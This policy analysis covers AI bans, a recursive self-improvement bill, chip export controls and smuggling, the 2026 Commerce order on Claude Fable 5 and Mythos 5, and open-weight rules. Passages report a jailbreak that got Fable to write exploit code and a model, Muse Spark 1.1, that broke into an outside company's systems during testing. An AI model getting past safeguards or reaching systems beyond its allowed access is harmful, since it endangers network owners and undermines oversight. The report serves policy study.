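*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban on whatever might cause human extinction is useless as law, because regulators have to act before the outcome. It argues that nuclear treaties worked by banning concrete precursors, and that an AI ban needs equally precise thresholds and liability that does not depend on intent. The bill follows only part of this advice, because its list of traits makes the ban apply at an earlier stage but sets no numerical thresholds. Its second definition of superintelligence, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is close to a definition by outcome, and nobody could safely run the decisive test.

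| Listed trait | What an inspector could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | How much of the research models do, and how fast results improve | How fast the company would have moved without AI |
| Hacking into computers | Whether the model can break into systems built for the test | How well defended those systems should be |
| Helping to design weapons | Whether people do better on harmless stand-in tasks with the model than without it | How much help is too much, and how closely the tasks resemble real weapons work |
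| Deceiving humans | Whether it can make someone believe something false | Whether bluffing in a game or writing a con man's lines on request counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Whether it has permission to change its own code or parameters | Whether it has the trait if it has the skill but no permission |

Of these traits, hacking is the easiest to check and deception is probably the hardest. If being able to bluff at poker counts as deception, nearly every chatbot has the trait. If only deception that nobody asked for counts, an inspector has to work out why a model produced a false statement, which is about as hard as establishing a person's intent.

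It is also much easier for a test to show that a model has a banned capability than that it lacks one. One successful break-in proves that a model can hack, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts. This helps prosecutors, who need a single demonstration, but an honest developer has no way to prove that a model is legal.

Measuring a model's effect on AI research would also require the company's internal records, which raises the same worry about trade secrets as inspecting a data centre.

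The ban on developing a system with precursor traits applies before anyone can test the system, so liability would largely depend on whether the developer was reckless. Today's leading models arguably have several of the traits, and anyone who trains a better one almost certainly knows that it might have them too. For the largest companies, the precursor ban would therefore work much like a ban on training new general-purpose models. For companies with less advanced models, the recklessness requirement could discourage testing, because a company's own test reports would be the best evidence that it knew of the risk. The lawyer's proposal of liability regardless of intent would remove that incentive, but it would also punish people who had no reason to expect the trait.

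### Casar's narrower bill

The day after METR published its estimate, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against RSI as a priority for the next Congress, and thought some Republicans might support the bill.

Such a bill would not cover a model whose only listed trait was an ability to hack, but it would keep the trait that requires the most difficult comparison. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

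Congress could make the narrower rule easier to enforce by regulating what companies do instead of what models can do. For example, it might require a named person to approve each large training run and each change that AI makes to the training code. An inspector could check this from the company's records, and a hospital that used the same model would not break the rule. A company could get around the rule by having an employee approve everything without reading it, so the rule would also have to limit how many changes one person may approve in a day.

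### Stopping alone or together

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their worry concerns premise 3, because the law would not reach developers abroad, and a superintelligence built there would be just as dangerous to Americans. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on them.

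This matters more the longer the halt lasts. President Trump said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If the lead were a year, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead. A permanent ban would use up any lead unless other countries also stopped. The objection is therefore much stronger against the ban than against the pause. However, the pause has no fixed end date and could last for years if Congress were slow to fund the department.

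Al Ramiah and colleagues make one of the more detailed cases for stopping everywhere. Since nobody can reliably test for unknown dangers, they would prevent all training runs above a set number of operations, whatever the developer's purpose. Their plan includes the tamper-proof chips mentioned earlier, tracking chips from the factory to the user, and limiting production and exports. They compare these technical, tracing and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if it loses one.

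The chips matter because inspections may be too slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible limit for a computing cluster. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Their plan therefore has to work before inspectors can arrive, but they admit that the hardware measures are not ready.

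They also accept that better training methods will make any fixed ceiling obsolete. They would lower it whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with fewer operations, using broad tests of ability and a wide safety margin. At the earlier rate of 2.5-fold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would fall within ten years to about 10²¹. A single Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, could exceed that in about six weeks, so the authorities would by then have to track individual chips.

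Some advocates of a treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. They again reason that a safe project looks the same as a dangerous one, because a team that wants a cheaper medical model and a team that wants superintelligence may be working on the same algorithm. The cap would not last without these restrictions, but they would be the broadest part of the treaty and the hardest to verify, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas that a few people work out on a whiteboard and try on a small model.

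## Export controls that replace end use with a whole country or a whole model

Chips are easier to track than ideas because inspectors can count them and exporters have to declare them. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both times, officials largely gave up judging each buyer's intended use. The chip rule covered a whole country, and the order on the models covered foreign nationals everywhere.

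### Purpose, buyer or destination

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes two ways American law restricts goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department can put an item on a list, usually based on its technical features, and require a licence to send it to certain countries. Or it can restrict any American item, listed or not, intended for a particular end use, such as missile design, or a particular end user, such as a company on its blacklist, the Entity List.

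An end-use control is the more precise rule. It leaves a Chinese hospital free to buy a computer, but it works only if the exporter knows what the buyer will do with it. An end-user control requires the exporter to know only who the buyer is, which can also be hard. The US Senate's *Letter to Trump Administration re Suspension of BIS Affiliates Rule* describes how blacklisted companies obtained American technology, including AI chips, through subsidiaries and shell companies that weren't on the list. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, but suspended the change within weeks as part of a trade truce with China.

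An official needs only the chip's specifications and a delivery address to apply a control based on performance and destination. This makes premise 3, that an enforcer can check whether something belongs to the class, much easier to satisfy when the shipper is honest, but the check fails if the address is false.

### Encryption keys and supercomputers

The United States has used controls of this kind before, on encryption. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and longer keys take longer to guess. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Exporters could not know whose messages the software would protect, so a foreign bank got the same weak version as a drug cartel. Netscape, which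 made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to most of the world.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Foreign companies had no reason to sell encryption this weak. In a 1999 survey, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The controls also did not cover printed books, so supporters of the American encryption program PGP printed its source code, sent the pages abroad and scanned them.

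The rule also restricted speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on expression. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, the government rewrote its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the scheme was constitutional.

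In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. The earlier limits were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The limits on supercomputers became outdated even faster. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, if it exceeded 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded the lower limit, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. In 2000 Congress's auditors called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link permitted machines into a more powerful cluster. The government kept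 raising the limits, and by early 2002 a single limit of 190,000 million applied to both kinds of buyer, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

Both rules were narrowed once their costs became clear, even though nobody had found a way to tell a bank's messages from a cartel's. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and ordinary products now exceeded the limits. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that governments relax a broad export rule when influential domestic companies lose sales because of it. Harm to foreign hospitals and universities probably has much less influence.

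### Why the chip rule covers all of China

Before 2022, most American controls on technology exports to China applied to particular companies or to military buyers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how the first Trump administration restricted specific firms, notably Huawei. In an interview with The Wire China, Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, called the 2022 rule a turning point because its limits on AI chips applied to the whole country.

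The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the official text of the rule, explains why the bureau imposed these controls. The bureau, which runs them for the Commerce Department, believed that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to watch its own citizens. It also said that "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses".

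That remark concerned Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Earlier controls generally applied to them only if they knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, but the new rule required a licence even when they could not find out whether they were. The bureau justified its controls on chip sales more by the risk of diversion, citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting the military.

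Supporters of the controls often make the stronger claim that civilian and military uses in China cannot be separated. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* that the Chinese system has no line between optimising an online marketplace and optimising military logistics. Former officials described the largest Chinese buyers of one Nvidia chip as "nominally civilian companies" and expected the military to use the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

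These are reasons to distrust a buyer's word, but they don't establish how often civilian chips reach the military or how often an official could have spotted the transfer. The bureau wrote only that telling the two apart had become more difficult. These frequencies matter for premise 4, which compares the harm averted with the lawful use lost. If one chip in three reaches a weapons laboratory, a ban blocks two civilian chips for each military one, but if one in a thousand does, it blocks 999.

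The rule can also be read as an attempt to keep China as a whole behind in AI. The title of Allen's analysis, "Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI", fits that reading. If that is the aim, refusing a Chinese online shop serves it, and the rule is hardly overinclusive. The bureau's text mixes this aim with the narrower one of preventing certain uses. It describes limiting China's ability to develop AI, but "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

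The bureau would presume that most licence applications should fail, but it made one exception for chip-making equipment going to a plant in China whose owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. It would consider those applications on their merits. Officials can check where a company has its headquarters much more easily than they can verify its intentions.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

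The rule measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but the rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The link speed matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model.

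Nvidia got its modified chips past the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips without reducing their processing power. The October 2023 amendment dropped the link-speed test and added limits based on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres, so that companies couldn't replace one large chip with several small, powerful ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). For a chip of its density, the restrictions began at 2,400.

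| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

Nvidia's H800 did almost everything the H100 could, so the 2022 limit restricted little. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it has fast memory and runs finished models well, and developers now gain much of their progress from using more computation when a model runs.

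In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip sales by country and covered model weights. TechNet, an industry group, objected that such broad controls would hand foreign markets to competitors, including Chinese ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. It had begun to require a licence for the H20 in April, but reversed course in July and in December decided to allow sales of the H200, which has a TPP more than six times as high. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the administration paired the December decision with a 25% tariff. Members of the US House of Representatives opposed the sales in the *Congressional Letter on Nvidia AI Chips* (2026), and a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026.

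Under the terms the Commerce Department published in January 2026, officials consider H200 sales case by case, and buyers may not use the chips for military purposes. This brings back the judgement about end use that the 2022 rule was meant to avoid, but the department did not announce a new way to tell military from civilian use. Either officials can check these buyers well enough, in which case the 2022 rule was broader than it had to be, or the new condition will be very hard to enforce. The narrower controls followed pressure from Nvidia and a promise of revenue more than any improvement in verification.

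### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Unlike designing a chip just below the limit, smuggling is illegal, and nobody knows how much of it goes on. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025. Both figures rest on incomplete evidence such as sellers' records and resale offers.

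Prosecutions give a firmer but much lower figure. In December 2025, on the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At about $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a single year.

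The bureau has had a small budget for enforcing these controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau spent $122 million on enforcement and was asking for $301 million. It also reports that by July 2026 the bureau had gone nine months without adding anyone to its blacklist, the longest gap since 2008. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places.

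Chinese companies can also use chips they never import. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held 4.8 million gigabytes of training data in total, which the engineers used to train a model in a rented data centre. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of a computer as an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change that, but it had not become law by late June.

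### Did the controls reduce Chinese computing power?

CSIS (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 proves the controls failed, as many critics claim. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model it released in May 2024 on A100 chips that it had bought before the 2022 controls took effect, and it trained R1 on H800s, which the government did not restrict until October 2023. The company had therefore bought most of its hardware legally, through gaps that the government has since closed. This is good evidence that a badly drawn limit wasted a year, but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese developer could do under a limit that worked.

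Several signs suggest that the controls did reduce Chinese computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* puts Chinese chips at least a generation behind and cites $16 billion in Chinese orders for American ones, which buyers would be unlikely to place if they had equally good chips at home. American Compass wants to ban all such sales, so it has a reason to emphasize a shortage. But Chatham House, which doubts that chip controls can hold back Chinese AI, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

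Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the large AI computing clusters in its data and China had about 15%, though the data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. The controls explain only part of the gap, because American companies spend far more than Chinese companies.

A smaller total does not necessarily leave the military with fewer chips, because it needs only a fraction of the country's computing power and can probably get its share first. If China has to ration chips, a start-up or a university may lose them long before a missile laboratory does. The evidence therefore supports the controls quite well as a way to slow China's AI industry, but much less as a way to keep chips from weapons designers, which was the concern behind the argument that officials couldn't tell buyers apart.

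### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military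 intelligence* that the letter took effect under threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

Under the letter, American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic turned both off for everyone that evening because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

| Who | Barred by the order? | Lost access? |
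|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign nationals in the US without permanent residence, including Anthropic staff | Yes | Yes |
| US citizens and permanent residents | No | Yes |
| American organisations using Mythos 5 for defence | Only their foreign staff | Yes |

Nationality is much easier to establish than intent, because a passport proves it and it rarely changes. But Anthropic hadn't collected it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people could sign up with an email address and a form that did not ask for nationality. Their IP addresses couldn't establish it either, since anyone can disguise an IP address with common software, and even a true location doesn't distinguish a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from an American one.

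A rough check would not have helped much either. Suppose 100 million foreign users had accounts and a check caught 99% of them. A million would still have had access without a licence, and Anthropic would have risked prosecution for each. It could have built a system of identity checks with a few months' notice, but the order gave it no time. A chip exporter can check whether a rule covers a product by reading the specification sheet. The class this order covered was easy to define but impossible to check that evening, so premise 3 failed.

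### Was the danger real?

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as a working cyber weapon. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

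Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The method "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws, which a programmer defending a system would also ask. When Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the one exploit.

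If those tests are right, the order kept very little from a foreign intelligence service, because it could have used another model. But the tests come from the company that wanted its product back, and they cover only the technique in Amazon's report. Another jailbreak might have unlocked more of Mythos's abilities, although no tester had found one that unlocked them broadly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, while the government did not publish its evidence.

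Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the government's action. If officials believed that a jailbreak had given foreigners access to dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical details later. This is a good argument for a pause of a few days, and it resembles the case for a deliberately overbroad rule, since officials could not tell a spy's account from an ordinary user's. It is less convincing as a reason to cut off Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company could identify and needed in order to repair the safeguards.

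It also doesn't explain why only one company received such a letter, when other models could apparently do the same things. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. R Street Institute and Rozenshtein discuss the suspicion that the order was partly a punishment. Nobody has proved this, but outsiders can't rule it out, because the order names one company and no criteria were published.

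### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau privately tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter and had often used them for chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) records notices to Nvidia and AMD some weeks before the 2022 rule.

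The regulation on military intelligence applies to listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals of every country, so even a nurse in Norway lost access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this mismatch odd. The government may have reasoned that a Chinese agent could pose as a Norwegian, but it did not explain its decision.

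A more basic doubt was whether anything had been exported. A user of Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if it releases the technology itself. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress would also have little need for the Remote Access Security Act if the bureau already had the power to control remote access.

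The government could have argued that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because foreign laboratories can copy part of the model's ability by training their own on its replies. *Harvard Law Review* finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds another argument more plausible, that a reply explaining how to attack a network is itself controlled information. That argument would justify blocking such replies, but it supports a ban on all access only if the safeguards can't block them.

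In the US House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members from both parties asked what facts the order was based on and whether the department had tested other models by the same standard. Kessler told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and had not needed review by other departments.

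### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Officials had replaced a nationality test with a list of names, which Anthropic could check. Fable 5 had no such list, because its users were the general public, and it stayed off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

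He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Under the terms reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to new models so they could test them before release.

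Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sent them to an older model. Anthropic sets such filters to refuse some requests that it knows are probably benign, because it can't reliably separate them from dangerous ones. The restrictions were still partly overbroad, but they now blocked certain requests instead of everyone who wanted to make them, which was a large improvement for a programmer in Norway.

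The order lasted 18 days, while the encryption limits lasted most of a decade. The difference fits the earlier pattern, since from the first evening the shutdown hurt American businesses and the people who defend American networks. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), the company dropped its case once access returned, so no court decided whether using a model is an export. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't show the government their models before release.

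## Restrictions on open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in one evening because the model ran only on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have shut down the company's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

A company that hosts its own model can try to stop dangerous users by asking who is opening an account, logging requests, refusing some of them and closing accounts. Once people download a model, they can run it without an account and remove its safeguards, and the developer receives no logs and cannot recall the file. Anyone who wants to apply a rule to all users at once must do so before the model is published, when nobody knows who those users will be.

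Premise 2, that an enforcer can't pick out the harmful cases in time, is therefore easy to accept when applied to users of open-weight models. It is harder to accept when applied to the models themselves, since a regulator can test a model before publication and try to stop only the dangerous ones. Premise 3 is also doubtful, because a file that anyone can copy is hard to keep from people who want it.

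### Early American decisions

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It considered how much danger they added to what people could already do with closed models and older technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It also advised officials to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the evidence changed. Open models have become far more capable since then, so the advice is of little help in judging the models of late 2026, but it is still useful to ask how much danger open models add.

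Six months later, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule became the first export control on model weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to many countries, but the rule exempted published weights. According to *The open weight paradox*, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The bureau also exempted adapted versions of open models unless the adaptation took a great deal of computation, which is rare.

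Under the rule, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but it could have published them worldwide without one. The bureau could reasonably expect few American companies to give away an expensive model just to avoid a licence application. That expectation depended on their commercial interests, and companies with other interests might behave differently. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before exporters had to comply, so the expectation was never tested.

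### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists several reasons for Chinese companies to publish model weights. Publishing attracts attention from investors and engineers and brings customers to Chinese cloud services, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for the companies to serve users themselves while training the next model. By October 2026, Chinese laboratories had become the global default for open-weight AI, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

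In July, Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, unsettled the American market, and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the United States could sanction foreign developers who stole from American companies by distilling their models. Some people alleged that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable 5.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, doubts this in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) because, allowing for the June shutdown, the public had had access to Fable 5 for less than four weeks when Bessent spoke. Outsiders can't easily settle the question by inspecting K3's weights, since they don't come with a list of the texts used to train the model. A ban on all Chinese open models would have removed the need to answer this question, but it would also have covered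 models that nobody had accused of copying.

Such a ban would have been deliberately overbroad if officials wanted to punish distillation but couldn't prove who had done it, though it would have fitted the aim of protecting American companies from cheap competitors quite closely. Neither aim has much to do with hackers or biological weapons, so evidence about those dangers wouldn't have justified the ban.

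Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed it. The letter argues that open weights increase competition among developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and that they let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It calls for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names within days. Anthropic, which had never published a model's weights, did not sign.

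Anthropic then said it did not favour a ban on open-weight models. The headline of Masnick's reply accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Masnick also warns that American restrictions would lead developers elsewhere to build on Chinese models, much as an earlier generation built the internet on the free operating system Linux. Both camps had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones and Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind.

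A condition on publishing a model can amount to a ban. A developer can test a model before publishing it but can't monitor everyone who uses it afterwards or guarantee that its safeguards stay in place. A law that required either would stop publication altogether. Slater finds that many safety proposals contain this mistake because their drafters assume that one company controls a product and what people do with it. In California, open-source developers pointed out such mistakes to lawmakers and got them corrected.

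The administration did not adopt a ban. In August it introduced a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models were exempt. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Chinese ones apparently were too. The White House did not plan to publish the review's terms, so outsiders couldn't check the reasons for either exemption.

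### China's draft controls

American restrictions on publication would have had little effect on the open models that worried Washington, because the companies that publish them are in China. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop these companies from publishing, but as of August 2026 it had chosen not to. Webster expected it to intervene only if it saw security risks that it couldn't reduce in other ways and that outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits.

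Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to lead China to restrict open-weight models, since the authorities already monitor the networks a dissident would need to reach a large audience. Serious attacks on Chinese computer systems or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons would be more likely to change officials' minds. Officials may also believe they have time, because if American models are ahead, American companies will probably encounter any new danger first, and China can watch what happens before it approves another release.

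On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne's report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, says the draft would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, which suggests that publishing a new model covered by the list could still need permission. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

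The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of the American order on Fable 5, which restricted people's access to a model that stayed on American servers. The draft leaves that kind of access alone and concentrates on cases in which the technology itself leaves the country. Its exemption for public technology makes sense if the aim is to prevent leaks, because licensing can't make that technology secret again. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so the draft may restrict few open releases, but it would give officials a way to stop one quickly.

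### Licences, equal duties and the SAFE AI Act

Some researchers have long wanted regulators, or at least developers, to keep the weights of the most capable models from being published. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of publishing some future models might outweigh the benefits, and that developers could provide many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. Their argument applies only to a small number of frontier models and gives no reason to restrict a small model that summarises letters on someone's laptop.

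*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that could have a similar effect. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

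A power to block release works as well on an open model as on a closed one, provided that officials use it before the model is published. The draft's other powers would work less well after publication. For example, the draft would allow emergency orders to halt a model. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called this authority to act against "a serious and immediate danger". A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can obey such an order by switching them off, but the developer of an open model can't halt the copies that other people have already downloaded.

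The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a stranger alters a published model and the altered copy damages a hospital's network. If the developer has to pay, no sensible company will publish a capable model, because it can't limit what strangers do. If it doesn't, liability gives developers little reason to worry about altered copies. A court or Congress would have to decide how much alteration ends the developer's responsibility.

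Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Webster estimates that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, which is the usual view in Silicon Valley. If that gap lasts, open models will match today's best closed models about a year before the main rules apply, even if Congress passes the bill tomorrow.

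MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models and wants the same duties for open and closed models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. MacCarthy sees no reason why Meta's plan to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, should excuse the company from testing whether the new model might do the same.

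Testing open-weight models is useful because most users don't want to remove the safeguards. If a model breaks into other people's systems when an honest user gives it an ordinary task, the developer can fix the fault before publication, and honest users will keep the fix. MacCarthy answers the usual objection, that testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards, by pointing out that users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. This is a weaker argument, because a company that hosts a model may notice and close the account.

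Testing a model with its safeguards on is much less informative for deliberate misuse. So before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and added little to what existing open models could do in biology. Equal duties for open and closed models would therefore have to allow for different tests, and a developer that can't withdraw a model needs a wider margin for error.

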